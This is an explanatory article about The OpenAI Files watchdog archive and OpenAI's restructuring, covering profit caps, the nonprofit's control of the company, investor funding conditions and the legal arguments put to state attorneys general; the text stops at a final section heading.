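# The OpenAI Files on OpenAI's restructuring: profit caps, nonprofit control and investor pressure

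## The OpenAI Files and the company structure of 2019

*The OpenAI Files* is an online archive of complaints about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two American nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025. Its four parts cover OpenAI's restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, the company's transparency and safety practices, and conflicts of interest on the company's board.

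Tyler Johnston, who heads the Midas Project, had collected material for about a year, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The files draw on over 200 sources, according to the groups' press release, the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). These include legal complaints, corporate disclosures, open letters and news reports. Media outlets had already reported much of the information, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Johnston told The Verge that this was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. In the press release, however, the groups call on OpenAI to keep its profit caps, and the Tech Oversight Project's director accuses Altman of lying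 to board members. The groups also state that they took no money, direction or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge.

The OpenAI Files reports three findings about the restructuring. First, OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns, which it had once capped at 100 times their investment. Second, OpenAI claimed to be preserving nonprofit control, but the details suggested that the nonprofit's board would lose some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission. Third, OpenAI was restructuring to satisfy investors who had made their funding conditional on such changes.

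Each finding compares OpenAI's plans with an arrangement that it adopted in 2019, so the findings make sense only once that arrangement is clear.

### Why a charity set up a business

Altman, Musk and a group of Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes AGI as a program that outperforms humans on most intellectual tasks. The nonprofit is legally a charity. It has no shareholders, and its directors may not run it for private gain.

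OpenAI's board therefore had a fiduciary duty to its mission of safe and widely beneficial AGI. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's interest, or for a stated purpose, rather than one's own. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose.

The Economist reported that OpenAI's founders' group had pledged $1 billion in donations, of which only about $130 million arrived by OpenAI's own account. The research had also become more expensive. In its announcement of 11 March, OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, told Kelsey Piper of Vox that OpenAI had "reached the limits of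 our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit".

A charity can't sell shares in itself, but it can own or control a business that takes investors' money, and OpenAI chose this route. It called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. TechCrunch reported worries at the time that the change would leave OpenAI no different from other AI startups.

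### The chain of control

The capped-profit company began as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In such a partnership, the limited partners contribute money or work and share in the returns, while a general partner runs the business. Investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the partnership. In its announcement, OpenAI left out the manager company and described the nonprofit itself as the general partner. In practice this made little difference, because the nonprofit's board directed the manager company.

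OpenAI LP became a limited liability company (LLC) named OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023, according to the filing quoted on KidzSearch's wiki page *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, held its interest in another group company, OpenAI Global, LLC. The conversion did not change the principle that the nonprofit was in charge.

This control would mean little if the managers owed their loyalty to the investors. Delaware law lets the members of a partnership or an LLC rewrite the managers' duties by contract, and OpenAI did so. According to the 2019 announcement, the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The investment papers opened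 with a warning to that effect in a large purple box. The operating agreement, the contract that governed the company, also put the mission ahead of profit.

According to The Economist, the company also kept the right to put all its profits back into research until it had built AGI, so investors could not insist on a payout. OpenAI warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The newsletter writer Zvi later quoted that line to criticize the company in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

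Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. These included decisions on payouts to investors and employees.

Under the terms of its first investment, in July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and technology chief, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if doing so conflicted with its mission. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's rights would end.

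### Who could enforce the mission

None of this covers the case where the board itself neglected the mission. Investors had no seat on the board and had agreed in writing to put the mission ahead of their own interests. A majority of the directors could appoint and remove directors under the bylaws, which led The Economist to describe the board as answerable only to itself. Members of the public, the intended beneficiaries, generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose.

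In American law, the attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, enforce the duties of charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general mattered here because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit there, and California's because OpenAI started and is based there. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote that the office can go to court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes or is persistently and pervasively mismanaged.

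The capped-profit company was a business, and the attorneys general do not normally police how a business ranks its investors against its ideals. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring through letters to the two attorneys general, explained in its follow-up letter that they had authority over this company because of two conditions. The LLC had changed its fiduciary duties by contract to match the nonprofit's, so that the mission and the Charter came first. The nonprofit also had full management control of the LLC, so its board had the power to act on that duty. Since the attorneys general could review the board's decisions, they could hold the company to the mission through the board. Both conditions were necessary. If the company's duties had run to shareholders, the board could not simply have ordered it to put the mission first. If its managers had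 been independent of the nonprofit, the attorneys general would have had no authority over it, even with the right duties in place.

The coalition was advocating for a position, but the officials saw their role similarly. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said in May 2025 that she would check OpenAI's latest plan against its charitable purpose and examine whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) that October also opens by referring to the state's charity laws.

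In the Tech Oversight Project's press release, Johnston called this a "fiduciary duty to humanity" and described it as a legal obligation to every reader of the archive. That is a little imprecise legally, because the duty was to a charitable purpose. A reader who felt cheated could complain to an attorney general but would have had great difficulty bringing their own claim. Johnston was right in substance, though, since the 2019 contract put the mission above returns and public officials had the means to enforce that priority.

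A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that OpenAI later proposed, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public benefit. The home page of *The OpenAI Files* compares OpenAI's 2019 promise to put the mission ahead of returns with its later description of a PBC as balancing these interests. OpenAI's structure page, in the copy kept as Longterm Wiki's *Our Structure*, instead compares the PBC with a conventional corporation, which has no mission that it must advance. Both comparisons are accurate, because a PBC's directors have a stronger duty to the mission than those of a conventional corporation but a weaker one than OpenAI's operating agreement imposed.

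The nonprofit's control over the company was fully tested once before the restructuring, with mixed results. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. No investor had a say, and Microsoft, which had put in more than $10 billion, heard only minutes before Altman did. Up to that point, the structure had worked as written. Then most of OpenAI's 700 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at the same trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. The board had full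 legal authority, but it did not control the staff and computing power the company depended on.

### How the profit caps worked

A profit cap was the most that an investor could receive, expressed as a multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI gave its reason in 2019: if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Altman put it more colourfully in a remark that Zvi quotes. OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". (A light cone, in physics, takes in everything that the present moment can still affect.)

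OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors, which included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would get only what the stake earned above the cap. If the $10 million stake earned $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

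A 2026 court exhibit shows that the University of Michigan invested $20 million early on and that its stake had a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, 100 times the investment. Under the 2019 structure, that was the most the university could ever receive, and only if OpenAI had the profits to pay it. The Next Web instead reported the figure as the stake's current value.

Later investors got different terms. OpenAI said at the outset that it expected the multiple to be lower in future rounds as the risk fell, and Fortune reported in July 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the 100x round. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new money. Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, are consistent with that remark. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported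 that Microsoft had a target of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion. That is roughly seven times its money, averaged over several investments.

The 100x cap therefore applied only to the first round. On the archive's home page, the two groups write in one place of "a maximum of 100x", which is fair for the original terms, but elsewhere they write simply of "100x caps", which is wrong for the later rounds. This shorthand weakens their argument, because the nonprofit had a stronger claim to very high profits from the later and much larger investments than a 100x cap suggests. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive $2.93 billion with a cap of 7x, against $2 billion with a cap of 100x.

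### The 20 per cent increase

That claim was also shrinking. In November 2023 The Economist mentioned a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year starting in 2025. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes 100 × 1.2ⁿ times after n increases. The table shows the effect on the same $10 million first-round stake, assuming that it earns $3 billion in total and that OpenAI pays nothing out before the date in question.

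| Yearly increases | Cap | Most the investor can receive | Nonprofit's part of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100x | $1.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 3 | 173x | $1.73 billion | $1.27 billion |
| 5 | 249x | $2.49 billion | $0.51 billion |
| 7 | 358x | $3.58 billion | nothing |
| 10 | 619x | $6.19 billion | nothing |

A cap that grows this fast still limits investors who are paid early, but it may never limit those who wait unless the company's profits grow even faster.

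It is unclear whether OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change, but the trial has confirmed it, at least for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave the $92 billion target and a 20% annual increase from 2025, according to Luciano-Adams and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. Luciano-Adams adds that the target would also rise with inflation, and that the increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. At 20% a year, the target doubles in just under four years. Musk's lawyer made this point to Nadella in court, and Nadella replied that the final figure could as easily have been zero, since Microsoft had taken a risk that no one else would.

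It is less clear whether the first-round investors got the same increase. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, spoke of annual increases for "investors" under the 2023 agreement, and the reported testimony includes no exception for the early ones. The Michigan figure of exactly 100 times could be the starting value before any increase, or it could mean that the increase did not apply. The table above therefore illustrates the reported rule and may not match what any first-round investor was due.

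Schizer also testified that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make $275 billion before it had paid every holder's target in full. The nonprofit was one of those holders. The agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed at $60.8 million and set its target at $6.08 billion, again 100 times, which is about 2.2% of the total. Everything beyond the $275 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, but each yearly increase for the investors reduced that remainder. If the 20% applied to the whole amount and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, the threshold would rise to about $684 billion after five increases.

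## The 2024 conversion plan and what investors asked for

### The $6.6 billion round of October 2024

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined it. Khosla Ventures, which had accepted the 100x cap in 2019, also joined.

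This time the investors received convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares once the borrower meets a stated condition. Reuters reported that, for the notes to convert, OpenAI had to become a for-profit business that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled and remove the cap on investors' returns (*OpenAI closes $6.6bn funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia*, The Irish Times, 2024).

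OpenAI had two years to complete the conversion. Reuters' sources said that if it missed the deadline, the investors could take back their money or renegotiate the valuation. According to *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, they could also claim 10% interest. If that was an annual rate, OpenAI would have owed about $8 billion by October 2026. It expected to lose more than $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.6 billion, so it could hardly have repaid the investors without raising money elsewhere.

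### The plan of 27 December 2024

OpenAI (2024) set out its plan in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and its stated public benefit would be OpenAI's mission. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leaders and staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

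OpenAI predicted that the result would be one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. In return, the nonprofit would have given up most of its powers over the business:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board had full management control and could dismiss the chief executive | The PBC would run itself under its own board |
| Ranking mission and profit | The mission came first | The PBC's directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others |
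| Profits above the caps | They went to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares would have no caps, so the nonprofit would get only its portion as a shareholder |
| Declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board decided, which would end Microsoft's rights to new technology | OpenAI did not say |

The nonprofit would still have had the votes that came with its shares, but OpenAI did not say how many. ProMarket (2025) described the planned holding as a minority stake, which would not normally be enough on its own to appoint or remove directors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, asked how the company would divide the voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He also worried that having a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

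The attorneys general would also have lost power, because the plan would have removed both the contractual duty and the nonprofit control that gave them authority over the business. They could still have supervised the nonprofit's grants and shares, but not decisions about when to release a model or how much to spend on safety.

Fortune (2024) expected the exception that kept AGI out of investors' hands to change under a more conventional structure. OpenAI had written that it now saw its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", which makes it harder to justify a contract that depends on when one particular system arrives.

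### How much of SoftBank's money depended on restructuring

The Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to lead a much larger round of up to $40 billion, valuing OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money. Part of this round also depended on restructuring, but reporters disagreed about how much. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes current investor funding in general as contingent on OpenAI reorganizing by the end of the year. The Obsolete article, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI would return $20 billion if it missed the deadline.

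The best source is SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), which sets out two payments. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April 2025 whether or not it restructured. In December it would receive up to $30 billion if it had restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it had not. The amount at stake was $20 billion, half of the round. SoftBank and its co-investors would have withheld this money, so OpenAI would not have had to return it.

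SoftBank defined the condition as a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what amount, so it includes the profit caps. SoftBank's announcement contains no requirement that the nonprofit give up control, although the full agreement may have included unpublished terms.

OpenAI met the condition by completing a restructuring in October 2025 in which the nonprofit formally kept control. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records the final payment on 26 December. By then SoftBank had supplied $30 billion and its co-investors $11 billion, slightly more than the original maximum.

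### Did investors drive the changes?

*The OpenAI Files*, by two watchdogs, states that OpenAI "has admitted that it is making these changes to appease investors", whose conditions included "allowing unlimited returns".

OpenAI wrote in its December post that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of capital it was seeking, but it did not mention any conditions on their investment. Its lawyers were more direct in May 2025. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that the investments it had secured "are conditioned on near-term structure changes" and that many other potential investors had declined because of the existing structure. OpenAI did not mention unlimited returns in either document, but ordinary shares have no cap, and Reuters had reported that removing the cap was a condition of the October round.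 OpenAI therefore admitted that the investments were conditional, though the word "appease" comes from the watchdogs.

The finding combines three separate claims: investors set conditions, those conditions caused the plan, and the plan harmed the mission. OpenAI and SoftBank have confirmed the conditions in writing, so only the second and third claims are in dispute.

The timing is mixed evidence on whether investor pressure caused the restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit structure as it finalizes funding deal* (2024) reports that OpenAI began to consider governance changes after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023, almost a year before the October notes. But investors were already pressing for change in that period. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) reports that Microsoft and others demanded governance changes after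 Altman's return. SoftBank's condition came three months after OpenAI announced its plan, so it cannot have caused the plan, but it moved the effective deadline from October 2026 to around the end of 2025.

Altman, as well as investors, stood to gain from the plan. It would have freed him from the authority of the board that had once dismissed him, and Reuters reported that the restructuring would give him equity. These facts don't prove a motive, but they make it harder to attribute the whole plan to outside pressure.

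Investors most clearly influenced the removal of the profit caps. OpenAI cited their demand for conventional shares as a reason for the change, and SoftBank attached a condition about payouts to $20 billion of funding. The evidence that investors forced the plan to end the nonprofit's control is weaker. It comes mainly from Reuters' unnamed sources on the October round, and OpenAI later dropped that part of the plan and still received all of SoftBank's money.

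The watchdogs also call this "exactly the type of investor influence" that the original structure was meant to prevent. The 2019 contracts stopped existing investors from demanding profits at the mission's expense, but they did not bind prospective investors, and OpenAI needed new money every year or two.

### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI answers that its mission requires the money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times what it had raised in cash donations. By late 2024 its large competitors were together investing hundreds of billions. In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. They argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

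The figures support OpenAI's claim that donations could never have paid for this work. They are less conclusive about whether investors with capped returns could have. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion under the caps, and SoftBank had committed to a round of at least $20 billion even if OpenAI never restructured. SoftBank probably expected the restructuring to happen, so its commitment doesn't clearly show that investors would accept caps. Still, the caps seem to have made capital scarcer and more expensive without cutting it off. OpenAI could also have negotiated higher caps, as it did in 2023 when it agreed to the 20% annual increases.

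The argument is an even weaker reason for the nonprofit to stop controlling the company. In the December post, OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That accurately describes the 2019 rules, but their purpose was to keep the board independent of financiers.

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that he could see no sum of money that would help the nonprofit pursue its mission better than controlling the market leader did. A former OpenAI employee, also speaking to Obsolete, compared the situation to asking what price a charity dedicated to making nuclear technology benefit humanity should accept in 1943 for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project.

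OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit's control matters little if the company falls far behind. This is a serious point, but its strength depends on how far behind a capped OpenAI would have fallen, and on whether a PBC free of the nonprofit would have used its lead more carefully than its rivals would. OpenAI offered no evidence on the second question, so it gave a good reason to change the terms for investors but a much weaker one to remove the nonprofit's control. The watchdogs cannot say OpenAI admitted that the plan would harm the mission, since OpenAI argued that the plan would help it.

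### Opposition before May 2025

A coalition of California foundations and nonprofits was among the first to organize against the plan. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led it, and in January 2025 they asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. On 9 April they submitted a formal petition, which about 60 members backed according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

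In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition asked Bonta to investigate and sue. It wanted him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to one or more nonprofits with genuinely independent boards. Its model was the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers fund independent foundations when they became for-profit companies. The coalition did not trust the existing board to protect the assets because it had failed to uphold its dismissal of Altman.

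The coalition was less careful about what those assets were worth. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, referred to "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". That was roughly the valuation of the entire company, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees. In February a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the coalition's petition treats that figure as their minimum value. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham.

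Twelve former OpenAI employees objected mainly to the nonprofit's loss of control. On 11 April they asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief supporting him. They wrote that the nonprofit agreeing to give up its controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. They also said OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic.

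The former employees' most specific argument concerned the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other project that took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. They argued that a company under shareholders' control could not credibly make this promise, because its owners would want it to race ahead. The promise also bears on OpenAI's case for more capital, which assumes that the mission requires OpenAI to stay in front. The Charter does call for OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, but under this promise the mission could also require it to stop competing.

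One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration that the Charter had served as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. He had since joined Anthropic, a competitor. But *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he also told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI responded that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", which did not address whether the nonprofit would remain in control.

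The judge refused to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help her with the legal questions then before her. She had already declined in March to block the restructuring while Musk's case continued. Dorff told Obsolete that the case would not reach a verdict before the end of 2025, which left only the attorneys general to enforce the mission until then. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both attorneys general, who had no deadline of their own, in time to collect SoftBank's last $20 billion.

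## The May 2025 decision and the archive's case against it

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its December plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business (*Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, wrote that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general.

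The rest of the plan changed little. The capped-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the same mission as the nonprofit. Investors and employees would hold ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit would become "a big shareholder", in Altman's words, with a stake that independent financial advisers would support. OpenAI did not say how large the stake would be or how many votes it would carry.

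Investors took the news calmly. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported Altman saying that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. Investors may have mainly wanted the caps gone and not minded the nonprofit, or they may have expected its remaining powers to be too weak to trouble them. The archive's two publishers argued something closer to the second explanation six weeks later.

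### Why OpenAI dropped the profit caps

Altman wrote to staff that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many great AGI companies. He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that a cap matters only if a company makes enormous profits, and strong rivals make such profits less likely. The nonprofit would then be giving up less than it seemed in 2019. A better argument for OpenAI is that if several companies are building AGI, capping the returns of one does little to spread the whole industry's profits and makes it harder for that company to raise money.

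But competition also reduces what the caps would cost investors. If OpenAI will never earn enough to reach them, they cost investors nothing, yet investors had made their removal a condition of funding. Some investors may have disliked an unfamiliar kind of investment. OpenAI's lawyers complained that the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", but Altman gave a different reason. In the same letter to staff, he wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone might eventually require trillions of dollars. Investors who supply that much will expect to get back more than they put in.

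Figures from the 2026 trial give a sense of what the nonprofit stood to lose. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to make $275 billion before the surplus went to the nonprofit, which also had a capped claim of its own worth up to $6.08 billion. Suppose that the nonprofit exchanged both claims for a quarter of the ordinary shares:

- If OpenAI paid out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get $50 billion instead of $6.08 billion at most.
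- If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $250 billion instead of about $731 billion.

The two arrangements break even at about $359 billion. That figure would be higher if the calculation included the newest investors and the 20% annual increases. The exchange is good for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well and bad if it does extraordinarily well, which is the outcome OpenAI created the caps for. To justify removing them, OpenAI needed to show how unlikely that outcome had become, but it published no such estimate.

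### How control could shrink without disappearing

According to *The OpenAI Files*, OpenAI "portrays itself as preserving nonprofit control while potentially disempowering the nonprofit". The fullest legal argument for this finding is in Not For Private Gain's two letters to the attorneys general.

The April letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), opposed the December plan. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, ten former OpenAI employees, and the Tech Oversight Project. The Tech Oversight Project also co-published the archive, so the two sources are not independent.

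In the follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) assessed the 5 May plan against the same six safeguards. OpenAI had published few details, so the coalition assumed that Delaware's default rules would apply wherever OpenAI had not promised otherwise. "No by default" therefore means that OpenAI could still have added the safeguard, for example in the PBC's certificate of incorporation (its founding document).

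| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Plan of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
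| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

By this count, the May announcement secured none of the six, and it confirmed the loss of the profit caps. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI later agreed to have a majority-independent board and to keep the Charter, which contains the promise to stop and assist.

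The coalition's argument starts from the difference between managing a company and electing the people who manage it. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could make any business decision itself. If executives wanted to release a model after a shortened safety test, the board could order them to wait. A controlling shareholder normally can't give such an order. The coalition quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions. If the PBC's directors approved the same release, the nonprofit could at most replace them and hope the new directors decided differently.

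New directors might not choose differently, because every PBC director has the same duty to balance the mission against other interests, whether the nonprofit or the investors chose them. The coalition argued that replacements would face the same circumstances and "might be required to make the same choice". This probably goes too far, since a duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that a Delaware court has since held that PBC directors need not pursue the highest sale price for stockholders at the expense of the company's public benefit. The law would therefore rarely force directors to choose profit over the mission, but it would often allow them to, which the 2019 operating agreement did not.

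Taylor also told reporters that the same people would sit on both boards for the time being. They would have to put the mission first as directors of the nonprofit and balance it against profit as directors of the PBC. They would also be the ones with the power to dismiss themselves if they got that balance wrong.

Few others could take the PBC's directors to court. Under Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If OpenAI were unlisted, plaintiffs would need shares worth $6 billion at its $300 billion valuation. The coalition added that, more than a decade after Delaware passed the law, there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's mission. The coalition did not discuss whether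 the nonprofit could sue. As a large shareholder it presumably could, but it could only ask a court to enforce the balance, not to put the mission first.

The attorneys general could oversee the company only through the nonprofit, so they would lose authority over it as the nonprofit did. If the nonprofit's board could only choose and dismiss directors, the attorneys general could only check whether it did so properly.

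The attorneys general's earlier authority also had limits. According to The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, regulators cannot substitute their own judgment for that of a charity's directors on matters within the directors' discretion. So even under the 2019 structure, an attorney general could not have stopped a release just because they would have waited longer. Losing that authority would matter most if the company clearly betrayed its mission and the nonprofit's board did nothing.

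### OpenAI's letter of 15 May

On 15 May, a month before the archive appeared, OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general. They were replying to the April petition from California foundations and nonprofits. OpenAI declined to comment on the archive to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune, as Nolan reported, so the letter is the closest thing to an answer to the archive.

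It settled who would choose the PBC's directors. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, so investors could not sell the company or change its mission without it. These powers exceed those of an ordinary shareholder. But the lawyers described no power to direct everyday decisions, such as when to release a model. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that he was glad the nonprofit could hire and fire directors but called this "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC".

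The lawyers insisted that the plan was neither a sale nor a conversion. They argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the capped-profit company, which it would simply exchange for shares in the PBC. This reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI was taking assets away from charity, provided the nonprofit got a fair price, but it leaves out the value of the management control the nonprofit would give up. The lawyers also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is weak because the foundation owns all of that company, whose directors have no outside shareholders to consider.

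The letter supports the archive on the central question, because it shows that the PBC would not work just as its predecessor did. OpenAI wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". But it also acknowledged that PBC directors must balance three interests, and presented "accountability to investors" as an advantage of the new structure. Earlier in the letter, the lawyers had described the existing company as "under no obligation" to make a profit.

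OpenAI admitted that many potential investors had turned it down, which Obsolete wrote seemed to contradict a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both can be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even after many investors decline. If Bloomberg's report was right, the old structure had not left OpenAI short of money in that round, though the investors who took part expected the structure to change.

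The lawyers were harsher about OpenAI's critics, writing that many of its most powerful detractors, including Musk, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", and that the petition's legal positions echoed those of competitors. Obsolete counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk's name in the letter. The petition did use Musk's bid to value the nonprofit's assets, but the lawyers offered no evidence that the petitioners were working with him. Orson Aguilar, one of the petitioners' leaders, complained to Obsolete about the insinuation and forwarded an email in which OpenAI had offered coalition members a partnership based on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Not For Private Gain said that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

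OpenAI's lawyers also denied that the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. The petitioners had made that claim on 9 April, when it fairly described OpenAI's announced plan.

### Did the plan end a "fiduciary duty to humanity"?

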